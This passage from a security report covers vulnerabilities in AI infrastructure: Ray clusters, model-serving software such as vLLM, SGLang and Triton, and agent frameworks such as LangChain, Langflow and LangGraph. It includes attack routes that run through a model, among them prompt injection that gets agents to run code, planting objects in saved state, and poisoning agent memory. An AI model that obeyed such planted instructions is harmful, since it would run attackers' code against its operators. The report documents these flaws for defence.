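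A second campaign became public on November 18, 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes it to a different group, which may have been active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread through each cluster. They mined cryptocurrency and had the means to steal data. A language model had probably written some of their code. Rival groups were breaking into the same clusters and shutting down each other's miners. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5. They had moved to GitHub by November 10, and when GitHub took down their files a week later, the attackers replaced the files the same day. The abstract of a talk at an OWASP (2026) conference in June described the campaign as still active and growing.

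Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The size of the increase is uncertain because the count includes decoys set up by researchers, and the article elsewhere describes the growth as tenfold, which does not match those two numbers. Still, many operators were exposing Ray to the internet after two years of documentation and warnings.

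### What Ray changed

Ray gained a built-in login in version 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025. When enabled, all parts of the cluster share one token and reject requests that lack it. Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called the feature "opt-out", but it was off by default when it shipped.

Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, argued that leaving Ray's login off by default was a flaw. VulnCheck published an advisory that scored it 9.3 and classed it as an insecure default setting. According to the advisory, Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a later release. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the original flaw as "disputed". The entry gives Anyscale's position that Ray belongs only on a tightly controlled network, and adds that newer versions offer a login.

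Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, showed that a trusted network does not fully protect Ray. Ray often runs on a developer's laptop, where outsiders cannot connect to it directly but the developer's browser can. Ray had a check to reject requests from browsers, but researchers found that it failed with Firefox and Safari. A malicious web page or advertisement loaded in either browser could therefore run commands on the laptop. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.4 for the flaw, which was fixed in version 2.52.0.

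Anyscale accepted CVE-2025-62593 as a vulnerability without dispute. CISA added it to the catalogue of exploited flaws on August 17, 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to patch. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a login stops this type of attack even when the browser check fails, because the malicious page cannot read or guess the token. Saglam now recommends the login on laptops as well as in production, and calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls". This is a change from 2023, when Anyscale worried that a login might do more harm than good.

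In February 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) recorded that Ray's browser protections blocked web pages from submitting jobs but not from deleting them, so a malicious page could shut down a running service. Version 2.54.0 fixed the problem, which has a severity score of 6.5.

Ray's developers then began to turn the login on by default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 does so when a Python script starts a new cluster on the user's own machine. A cluster started from the command line gets the login only if a token already exists, and otherwise Ray prints a warning. According to the documentation for version 2.61, that version turns the login on for every cluster unless the operator disables it. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, Python's public package index, was 2.60.1, so the wider default had not yet reached users.

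The login has limits that lend some support to Anyscale's original concern. The token never expires, Ray stores it as readable text, and anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can copy it. Ray's *Security* still tells operators to put clusters on an isolated network. It also advises separate clusters for work that must be kept apart, because Ray does not isolate jobs from each other. A new default also does not protect old installations. Saglam suggests looking for outdated copies of Ray in places that teams tend to forget, such as the images used to build new machines and long-running notebook environments.

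## Model serving software

A company can keep Ray or a notebook server on a private network, but the software that serves a public assistant must accept text, images and audio from strangers. Several programs behind the public interface, often on several machines, share the work. Many of the flaws in model serving software arose because developers assumed that these programs would receive messages only from each other.

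### The path of a request

Suppose a user sends an assistant the web address of a photo and asks what the photo shows. The request first reaches a web server, which checks the user's API key if the operator has set one. Operators usually think of this check as the trust boundary.

The server converts the text to tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works with, and downloads the photo. The download crosses a second boundary, because the user chose the address and the server connects to it from inside the company's network. Decoding the file crosses a third, because a small file can take up a huge amount of memory once decoded. vLLM's *Security* guide mentions a compressed table of a few hundred bytes that would unpack to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks the declared size before unpacking such a table and limits images and audio in similar ways.

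A scheduler then groups the request with others for worker processes that run the model on the GPUs. A large model may need several machines, each holding part of the weights and exchanging intermediate results over a network. The processes communicate through sockets, the endpoints of network connections. An answer on vLLM's forum, in *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, says that these sockets are for internal use and closed to outsiders. But the security guide warns that a PyTorch component used by vLLM listens on every network interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. Developers have often treated this internal traffic as trusted and left out logins and encryption, so an outsider who can connect to one of the sockets is trusted too.

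Finally, the server turns the model's output tokens back into text and sends the answer. It sends error messages the same way, and these can include internal details.

A shared server can also leak information between customers. vLLM caches its work on the opening of each prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner. A user can therefore guess how someone else's prompt begins and test the guess by timing the reply (CVE-2025-46570). In research cited in the guide, cached openings could be told from new ones almost perfectly when they were only eight tokens long. An operator can prevent the attack by giving each customer a secret value that keeps their cached work separate. vLLM leaves this separation off by default because it makes the cache less useful.

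### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, the company that reported the attacks on Ray, found a vulnerability in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack's processes exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. Llama Stack used this function on a socket that required no login. Because a pickle can run code while it loads, anyone who could connect to the socket could run commands on the server.

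Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on September 29, 2024, and Meta released a fixed version, 0.0.41, on October 10. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, Meta replaced pickle with JSON messages that the receiver checks against expected types. The flaw was in Meta's own default code for running models, so it did not affect users who had connected Llama Stack to another provider. The maintainer of the ZeroMQ library agreed that the function was unsuitable for untrusted sources and added a warning to its documentation.

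The researchers then found nearly the same code in five other projects, and in November 2025 they named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo Security traced some of the repetition to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular serving framework, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no evidence of copying for Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM or Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Their developers may have made the same mistake independently, since the library made it easy to make.

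| Software | Identifier | Response | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle, October 2024 | Fixed |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New engine on by default | Old engine still vulnerable |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Message authentication, May 2025 | Fixed in 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle, June 2025 | Fixed |
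| SGLang | None | Partial changes | Incompletely fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None | Unfixed |

These fixes do not give equal protection. Like safetensors, JSON and the more compact msgpack hold only data, so a hostile message can at worst contain bad values or trigger a mistake in the parser. Nvidia instead added message authentication. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. This blocks senders who lack the key without changing the message format, so it is easier to add to a project that passes complicated Python objects. But the receiver still unpickles any message that passes the check, so an intruder who steals the key can run code as before. TensorRT-LLM has had more flaws of this type since then, and Corgea cites a later change by Nvidia that removed pickle from the code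 that handles weights during reinforcement learning.

vLLM's case is the least clear. Oligo's timeline calls the flaw fixed because vLLM had moved to a new engine, V1, which does not have it. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, published on May 6, 2025, records that the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine, V0. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and a repair would have meant extensive changes. The flaw also affected only models split across several machines in a particular way, which the maintainers thought uncommon. In that arrangement the secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what it sends. An attacker therefore had to control the primary machine first or redirect traffic on the local network. The maintainers' decision was defensible for most users, but anyone who had kept V0 for such a cluster had only the advice to use a secure network. One compromised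 machine could then give an intruder all the others.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. This total doesn't show how many machines are vulnerable, because plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ and much of it never unpickles a message.

### Why one flaw scored 6.3 and 9.3

The Hacker News listed the Llama Stack flaw with a severity of "6.3/9.3". The two numbers come from different organisations and different versions of the CVSS scale. The security company Snyk scored the flaw 9.3 on version 4.0 and 9.8 on version 3.1. Oligo attributed the 6.3, a version 3.1 score, to Meta. However, the CVE record in GCVE (2024) shows that Meta published it without a score, and that CISA's programme for adding details to CVE records entered the 6.3 the next day.

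CVSS 3.1 adds an exploitability score and an impact score, then rounds the sum up to one decimal place. CISA's entry assumes that the attacker has low privileges and can do only limited damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives 2.84 + 3.37 = 6.21, rounded up to 6.3. If all three kinds of damage are high, the impact score rises to 5.87 and the total to 8.8. If the attacker also needs no privileges, the exploitability score rises to 3.89 and the total to 9.8, which is Snyk's CVSS 3.1 score.

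The higher-scoring assumptions fit the flaw better. The socket required no login, and anyone who can run commands on a server can usually read, change or stop whatever it handles. CISA's own entry rates the technical impact as "total" in a separate field, which is hard to reconcile with limited damage. An organisation that patched in order of score might still have left this flaw unpatched for weeks because of the 6.3 score.

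Oligo's article gives the TensorRT-LLM flaw a severity score of 9.3 from the National Vulnerability Database, but the record in GCVE (2025) contains only Nvidia's own score of 8.8, for an attacker who already has local access to the machine.

### SGLang after ShadowMQ

SGLang's developers acknowledged Oligo's analysis in 2025 but did not remove the pattern from their code. The project lists xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its adopters. On March 12, 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, disclosed two more places where SGLang unpickled messages from sockets that required no login. One was in the module for generating images and other media, and the other in a system that splits input processing among machines. A third flaw affected a script for replaying crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

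Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in the same media module. The module's scheduler unpickled incoming messages and accepted connections on every network interface by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-7301, a score of 9.8 and traces it back to version 0.5.5. CERT/CC notified the maintainers on April 2, but when it published on May 18 it had received no reply and knew of no patch.

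Another case followed on July 16, in a subsystem that keeps backup copies of parts of a model. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) noted that the developers had begun to move the code to msgpack and had added a setting that turns pickle off for internal messages. Pickle was still the default. On July 30 CERT/CC disclosed six more flaws, again without patches. In one, SGLang had tried to make unpickling safe by forbidding a list of functions, but the list was incomplete, as such lists in model scanners tend to be.

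Between March 12 and the end of July, CERT/CC published 13 vulnerability identifiers for SGLang, eight of which concerned the unsafe loading of Python objects. SGLang used pickle throughout its code, and the developers had been fixing individual uses while outside researchers kept finding others. Most of these flaws required an optional feature, so an ordinary text-only server would have avoided several of them. SGLang has since released version 1.0, but its *Environment Variables* documentation still lists every network interface as the server's default address.

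### Fetching remote media: LMDeploy

LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can run models that answer questions about pictures. Before version 0.12.3, it downloaded pictures from any web address in a user's request without checking whether the address belonged to an internal machine. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

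The consequences can be worse than that score suggests. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) points out that GPU machines in the cloud often have broad permissions to read stored models and training data. An outsider who used the flaw to steal the server's cloud credentials, as attackers did with MLflow, would have those permissions without running code on the machine.

Sysdig set up a decoy server running the vulnerable version of LMDeploy and recorded an attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. This was about three and a half days after the project first published the advisory on its own page, on April 18. Nobody had released exploit code. In eight minutes, the attacker looked for cloud credentials, databases and other internal services, and tried a management function that can disconnect machines in an LMDeploy cluster. One attack on a decoy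 can't show how many real servers attackers reached, but it shows that at least one attacker was watching for flaws in a fairly obscure serving tool, as with Marimo two weeks earlier.

LMDeploy's first fix was incomplete. It rejected private addresses but did not check again after a redirect, so a public address could still send the server to a private one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), published on July 21, records this second flaw as affecting versions up to 0.14.0, with a severity score of 7.7 on the current scale. The six flaws that CERT/CC disclosed that month included a related one in SGLang, where the picture's address could also point to a file on the server.

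vLLM's guide recommends a list of permitted domains for media, and suggests turning off redirects as well. That works for a company whose pictures all come from its own storage, but it is awkward for a public assistant whose users paste links from anywhere. Operators of such a service can instead stop the server from opening connections to internal addresses at the network level, which holds even if the check in the software is wrong. Sysdig also recommends the newer version of Amazon's internal credential service, which requires a token that a simple picture download cannot obtain.

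### Shared memory: Nvidia Triton

Nvidia's Triton Inference Server runs models from many different libraries by passing each request to a backend, a component that runs that type of model. The backend for Python models has a C++ part that receives the request and a separate Python process that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write directly, so they don't have to copy large tables of numbers between processes. The region stays private only if outsiders don't know its name.

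*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a chain of three flaws in the Triton server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). An error message could disclose the name of the backend's private memory region. Triton also lets clients share their own memory regions with the server, but it did not check that a region named by a client belonged to that client. Together, these mistakes could let an outsider without an account read and change the backend's private memory, and possibly take over the server. Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and Nvidia released the fix, version 25.07, on August 4. Wiz withheld the details of the last stage.

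Unlike with ShadowMQ, replacing a data format would not have helped with this type of flaw. The C++ part of the backend works with memory addresses, and if someone else can alter them, the program may read or write in the wrong place. Nvidia had to protect the boundary around the shared region itself, which took more than one round of fixes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) describes another flaw in the same region that could crash the server, which Nvidia fixed in version 25.08. Other parts of Triton have needed fixes since. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), from May, covers an authentication bypass, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned in September of vulnerabilities in versions up to 26.06.

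### Management functions without a login

Serving software has functions for operators as well as users. An operator may need to pause a server, add machines or load new weights. Loading new weights is routine in reinforcement learning, because the training program repeatedly generates answers with the current model, adjusts the weights and sends the new ones to the serving machines.

According to the CERT/CC notice of July 30, an SGLang server with no API key configured let anyone on the network start a transfer of all its model weights to another machine (CVE-2026-15978). An attacker would not need to run code or defeat a password. Another flaw in the same notice affected servers with only an administrator's key set, where a server information page disclosed the server's keys to visitors.

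vLLM has a comparable gap that its developers document openly. An operator can set an API key, but the key covers only certain groups of web addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can still pause it, cancel other users' requests or change the model's weights through functions outside those groups. The same person can also use the model itself without a key, because one of the uncovered functions, provided for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, does the same work as the protected ones. The CVE Program's exemption for insecure defaults may not apply here. The gap is well documented but probably not widely known, since a person who sets an API key has good reason to think that the server now requires one.

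### What vLLM leaves to the operator

vLLM's guide describes all traffic between the machines in a cluster as "insecure by default" and makes the operator responsible for an isolated network. It also tells operators to control access to several other things:

- internal ports, including those that PyTorch opens on a single machine
- web functions that the API key does not cover, which the operator should block with a reverse proxy, a separate server that forwards only approved requests
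- an optional second interface for other programs, which has no login or encryption
- cache folders, because vLLM loads their contents without checking them and some of the file formats can run code
- any Ray cluster that vLLM runs on, because vLLM by default copies nearly all of the main process's settings, which may include access tokens, to every worker machine.

An earlier version of the guide covered only the network, firewalls and media addresses. The additions describe both new features and risks that operators already faced but had not been told about.

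There are good reasons to leave securing the internal network to the operator. The workers exchange large amounts of data for every token, and PyTorch's developers omitted access checks from this traffic for speed, which vLLM cannot change. A company with a GPU cluster usually has people who can set up a private network, and a firewall rule that opens only the public port deals with most of the list at once.

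The argument is weaker for the management functions. They share a port with the public service, so a firewall cannot separate them, and the operator needs a proxy that examines each request. Checking a key takes very little time and operators rarely call these functions, so speed is not a reason to leave them open. Many operators will also not read the guide closely enough to learn that their key does not protect every function. Warnings in Ray's documentation did not keep operators from exposing Ray to the internet.

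Isolation also protects less once an outsider can influence something inside the network. A flaw like LMDeploy's lets an outsider make the public server send requests for them. vLLM's optional code interpreter runs model-written programs in a container that may be able to reach internal services, so a test that uses it may be less isolated than it seems.

The protection that vLLM does provide has also failed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 9.1, that let users bypass the API key check on protected functions in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, which fixed it in June 2026. An operator who had followed the advice to put a proxy with its own login in front of vLLM would have had a second barrier.

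A fairer division of responsibility would make the operator responsible for the private network and have vLLM require a key for every function that can change or stop the server. Its developers already take a similar approach by disabling the most dangerous development tools, and plugins that add web functions, by default.

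## Agent orchestration frameworks

Model-serving software returns a model's text to the user, but an agent framework also searches that text for actions to carry out. The framework therefore has to check the model's output as well as its other inputs.

### The agent loop and its weak points

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent which month in a spreadsheet was the best. The framework writes a prompt that contains the question, a list of tools the model may call and anything saved from earlier conversations. The model replies with text that names a tool and its input. A parser extracts these, and the framework calls the tool. The framework saves the result with the conversation so far and adds the result to the next prompt. The loop repeats until the model answers the manager.

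Every step can have a conventional flaw. The parser may rebuild Python objects from the model's text when it should only read plain values. The tool may run its input as code, or use it as a file name or web address without checking where it leads. The framework may load its saved state from a format that can run code, such as pickle. Writing the next prompt also carries some risk, because some of the template languages used to fill in prompts can call functions. The loop usually sits behind a control interface where people build and start agents, and someone who gets into that interface can often supply code directly.

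The attacker's route affects which defences work. A login or a firewall can keep strangers out of a control interface, but a login does not block hostile text in a document that an authorised user asks the agent to read. When hostile text has to pass through a model, the attack succeeds only if the model copies it into a tool call, which is never certain.

### LangChain's early calculators

LangChain's first serious flaws closely resembled the calculator that used eval. Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain's maths tool had the model write a line of Python and then ran it. Anyone who could influence the question might get the tool to run other code. This flaw, CVE-2023-29374, affected versions up to 0.0.131.

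The developers switched the calculator to numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, but numexpr itself passed text to Python's eval, and the vulnerability received a second identifier, CVE-2023-39631. A related LangChain tool, which solved word problems by writing short programs, also had an incomplete fix. Its developers blocked some dangerous operations, but researchers found one they had missed, and the tool received another CVE.

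LangChain later moved several code-running tools into a separate package labelled experimental. Its agent for spreadsheet files now does not start unless the developer sets the `allow_dangerous_code` option. This requirement plainly warns developers who build on LangChain, but users of their applications may never see the warning.

### Langflow's code checker

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting components on a screen into a "flow". Each component is backed by Python code that users can edit, and Langflow runs this code on the server without a sandbox. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, described this as remote code execution "as a feature" and called several earlier Langflow CVEs questionable because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had an account or that the owner had not set up logins.

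Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, looked for ways to attack Langflow without logging in when logins were enabled, and spotted a suspicious function within minutes. Langflow checked users' code for mistakes through a web function that required no login. The checker defined the functions in the submitted code without calling them, but Python evaluates some parts of a function when defining it, so the check could run an attacker's code. MITRE (2025) records this flaw as CVE-2025-3248, with a severity score of 9.8, and lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected.

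Horizon3.ai reported the Langflow flaw on February 22, 2025, and had to follow up through a public GitHub issue, a bug bounty service and email. The maintainers merged a fix on March 5 but did not release it until version 1.3.0 on March 31. Langflow's code is public, so anyone could have studied the fix for almost four weeks before its release. Someone published an exploit on April 9, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5. According to Recorded Future's *Langflow*, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 361 IP addresses trying to exploit the flaw.

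The fix required a login to use the checker but did not add a sandbox. Sunkavally pointed out that any ordinary user could already run code on the server by design. The same function caused another flaw, CVE-2026-0770, which affected versions up to 1.7.3, according to AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)*.

### Two Langflow flaws that went through a model

Langflow's CSV agent answers questions about spreadsheet files. It relies on LangChain's CSV agent, in which the model writes Python and a tool runs it. Langflow's developers had hardcoded the `allow_dangerous_code` setting to "true". OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (February 27, 2026) notes that users could not turn it off. A person chatting with the agent could therefore try to make it run code of their choosing. The flaw, CVE-2026-27966, affected every version before 1.8.0.

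Its CVSS score is 9.8, the same as the code checker's, although this attack works only if the model cooperates. That score is for an attack that is easy and needs no account. CVSS has no field for the chance that a model refuses, so two flaws with equal scores can differ considerably in how reliably an attacker can exploit them.

Langflow's Agentic Assistant, which uses a model to write new components for users, had the same flaw as the code checker. Before version 1.9.0, Langflow ran the model's code on the server while checking whether it was valid. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* gives the flaw a score of 9.9 and explains that an attacker needed access to the assistant and some influence over what the model wrote.

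### The flaw attacked within 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 let visitors run their own Python code on a Langflow server without logging in. Langflow lets an owner make a flow public, for example to put a chatbot on a website. The function that starts public flows also accepted an optional replacement for the stored flow, including the Python code in its components, and the server would run it. The finder, writing on HackerNoon, traced the flaw to the same kind of unsandboxed call to the interpreter as in 2025, reached through a different web function. Requiring a login could not have fixed the flaw, because public flows have to work without one. OSV's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) proposed that the function stop accepting replacements, so that visitors could run only what the owner had saved.

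GitHub published the advisory on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Researchers at Sysdig set up vulnerable decoys within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks from six IP addresses over the first two days. Four of the addresses probably belonged to one operator running an automated scan. The most advanced intruder copied the server's settings and searched for files containing passwords and keys, which in a typical Langflow installation give access to databases, cloud accounts and model providers.

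Sysdig found no separate exploit code on GitHub at the time and concluded that attackers had worked from the advisory, which included a complete demonstration. OSV last updated its copy of the advisory 11 minutes after publication, so the demonstration was available by then. Attackers were even quicker to target Marimo and LMDeploy a month later.

It is less clear when users could first install a fixed release. The original advisory lists versions up to 1.8.1 as affected, while OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) lists all versions before 1.9.0. Version 1.9.0 came out on April 14, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). If it was the first fixed release, users went four weeks without one, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on March 25, before 1.9.0 came out. In the meantime, users could turn off public flows or block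 access to the function.

### File uploads and automatic login

CVE-2026-5027 is a path traversal flaw in Langflow's file upload function. It let users write files outside the intended directory, which can often be used to run code on the server. The security company Tenable reported the flaw in January 2026 and published it on March 27, after several failed disclosure attempts, according to SecurityWeek. The Stack reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw, but the fix seems to have taken less time, since it was included in version 1.9.0, released in April.

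MITRE's *Langflow* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.8, assuming the attacker has an account. Langflow's default settings made an account unnecessary, because an option called automatic login gave every visitor the rights of a superuser, the most powerful type of user, without a password. If the attacker needs no account and everything else stays the same, the score rises to 9.8, as in the Llama Stack calculation. The default also affects how to judge Langflow's oldest CVEs. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, written by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, includes CVE-2024-37014, one of the CVEs Sunkavally had called questionable, in a list of exploited flaws.

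VulnCheck ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. An intruder used the upload flaw in May 2026 on a decoy with automatic login enabled, and over the next two weeks installed tools for stealing credentials and controlling the machine remotely. An intruder got into another decoy through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after that flaw was fixed. This attacker mined cryptocurrency, turned off the system's audit log and began looking for other victims. VulnCheck counted over 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws on its decoys. That count is a better measure of how persistent automated attacks are than of how many real victims there were.

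Estimates of how many Langflow servers are reachable vary widely:

- Sunkavally cited more than 500 in April 2025, from the scanning company Censys.
- Recorded Future cited 1,050 from another scanner, Shodan, and cautioned that some might not be vulnerable.
- SecurityWeek reported about 7,000 in June 2026, but Hexnode notes that this figure includes historical data.
- Reiter and colleagues found "hundreds" that were both active and vulnerable.

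The last figure is the most relevant to the risk from known flaws. The 500 and 7,000 figures come from different methods, so they are not reliable evidence of growth.

### Why Langflow's flaws recurred

| Identifier | What went wrong | What an attacker needed | First fixed version | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checker ran submitted code | Network access | 1.3.0 | May 5, 2025 |
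| CVE-2026-27966 | CSV agent ran model-written code | A chat with the agent and a compliant model | 1.8.0 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public flows accepted new code | Network access and a public flow | 1.9.0 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33873 | Assistant ran code while checking it | Access to the assistant and a compliant model | 1.9.0 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Uploads could write outside their folder | An account, or automatic login | 1.9.0 | Not listed |
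| CVE-2026-13448 | Block list missed some components | Network access | After 1.10.1 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Poor control of generated code | Network access | 1.13.0 | Not listed |

Langflow runs its users' code without a sandbox, so every endpoint that can reach the interpreter needs correct access controls. The maintainers fixed these endpoints one at a time, much as SGLang's developers did with their uses of pickle. The public-flow endpoint needed more than one fix. After the March flaw, Langflow checked public flows against a list of components that can run code. Rapid7 reported that the list was incomplete in versions up to 1.10.1 and that the missing components included the CSV agent, whose own flaw had become public months earlier.

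Automatic login made these mistakes more dangerous. Langflow's code contained a warning that the option was suitable only for development, yet it was on by default until version 1.13.0, released on October 22, 2026. That version also fixed two critical flaws that could be exploited without an account, including an authentication bypass. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that both had been present since version 1.0.0. IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, attributed one of the flaws in the same bulletin to an incomplete repair of an earlier automatic-login fix. Another flaw let a user with few privileges get the Agentic Assistant to produce code that ran commands on the server. It came seven months after the first flaw in that feature.

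A long list of CVEs can also mean that researchers are looking closely, and they look closely at Langflow because it is popular and attackers want the keys it holds. On October 29, IBM published records for 29 more Langflow flaws, which may reflect a thorough review rather than a sudden decline in quality. But scrutiny does not explain why flaws kept appearing in the same functions after repairs. A sandbox around the interpreter would have limited the damage from nearly every flaw in the table, even before anyone had found it.

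Attackers have used many of these flaws. Reiter and colleagues listed 12 exploited Langflow vulnerabilities, only one of which was known to be exploited before 2026. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, on September 1. At the end of October, CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws but not the upload flaw, even though VulnCheck had seen an intruder use it.

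After an attack, the owner of a Langflow server may need to replace the secret key that signs its login tokens as well as update the software. An older flaw, CVE-2026-33497, affected versions before 1.7.1 and let a stranger read files from the server, including this key. Someone who copied the key could still forge a login after the update. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 IP addresses in the second half of August.

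### Saved state in LangChain and LangGraph

Agents save their state so that they can continue a conversation, recover from a crash or wait for a person's approval. LangChain saves its objects as JSON and marks them with a reserved name, which the loader uses to identify what to rebuild. Until December 2025, it did not distinguish these objects from ordinary data containing the same name, so data from outside could be saved as text and loaded as an object. This flaw, CVE-2025-68664, has a severity score of 9.3.

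LangChain's loader built objects only from trusted packages, but it could also fill in secrets from the server's environment, where many operators keep API keys. Hostile data could arrive in a model's reply because LangChain saves some of the reply's extra fields along with its text. A prompt injection could therefore plant data that took effect later, when the application loaded it. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package mark such data as plain text and no longer read secrets from the environment by default.

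LangGraph, from the same company, organises an agent's work as a series of steps and saves checkpoints of the agent's state as it goes. CVE-2025-64439, disclosed in November 2025, was a flaw in how it loaded these checkpoints. LangGraph normally saved state in msgpack but switched to a form of JSON when the text contained certain invalid characters. The loader for that JSON could call Python functions named in the data. An attacker who got suitable text into an agent's state could therefore force the switch to the more dangerous JSON format. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package limits what the loader can build.

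Two more flaws involved the database that stores the checkpoints. CVE-2025-67644 was an SQL injection flaw, so text supplied by a user could change a database query. CVE-2026-28277 affected the msgpack loader, where LangGraph used msgpack's custom types to rebuild Python objects. An attacker first needed to be able to change the stored checkpoints, which makes this flaw less urgent. Still, a company may let many programs write to a database without meaning to let them run code on the machine that hosts its agents.

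Altered state can also do harm without any flaw in the loader. In Ruflo, an open-source platform for coordinating groups of agents, changes to the agents' memory could outlast the patch. An update replaces the program but not the stored memory, so a false instruction that an intruder saved there goes into later prompts as if the agent had learned it. The owner has to inspect the memory or restore a copy from before the break-in. Inspection is difficult because a planted sentence can look like any other note, and no malware scanner would recognise it.

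### Paperclip and unequal checks

Paperclip is a platform for running companies staffed by AI agents. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in it that the security company Oasis Security published in August 2026. The worst, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10. Anyone could register without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful key. Only administrators could create a company directly, but importing one required less authority, and an imported company could contain an agent configured to run any program on the server.

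As in Langflow, starting programs was a legitimate feature. The mistake was applying different checks to two functions with the same effect. Version 2026.416.0 requires administrator rights for both.

Another of the flaws, with a score of 9.6, affected Paperclip's local mode, which treated every request from the developer's computer as an administrator's. A malicious web page could send such requests through the developer's browser, much as in Ray. Attackers could exploit all three without prompt injection.

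### Who should sandbox the tools

Framework developers have a reasonable case for leaving sandboxing to application developers. A tool that runs Python is useful because it can do many things, and the framework's developers cannot know whether it will run on a disposable test machine or next to a customer database. In its security policy, LangChain tells developers to limit their applications' permissions and to assume that a model may use any permission it has. Microsoft describes AutoGen Studio, its visual tool for building groups of agents, as a research prototype and leaves logins and other protections to anyone who deploys it, so a company that puts it on the open internet has ignored a clear instruction.

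Critics argue that most people keep the default settings. Langflow has published security advice, but Reiter and colleagues think many new users skim over it, and the software is designed to make sharing a flow on the internet easy. However, Sunkavally believed in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had logins turned on, which would mean that many owners do change a dangerous setting. Those owners were still exposed to CVE-2025-3248, because the code checker did not require a login even with the setting on.

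Safer defaults are practical, though somewhat less convenient. In January 2024, AutoGen began running model-written code in a Docker container by default, and AG2, which split off from AutoGen later that year, inherited this approach. Users without Docker get an error and have to install it or turn the protection off. A container is an imperfect barrier, but this default keeps model-written code from running directly on a user's machine unless the user chooses to allow it.

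The developers' argument therefore depends on whether the user has a real choice. It is fair to hold a programmer responsible for setting an option with "dangerous" in its name. The argument is much harder to defend for Langflow's CSV agent, because the framework's developers had turned the option on themselves and gave users no way to turn it off.

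## Coding agents and tool connectors

Attackers could reach Langflow because its owners had put it on the internet. A coding agent usually runs on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't connect to it directly, but hostile input can still reach it through the projects the developer opens, the web pages in her browser and the outside tools she connects.

### What a coding agent can reach

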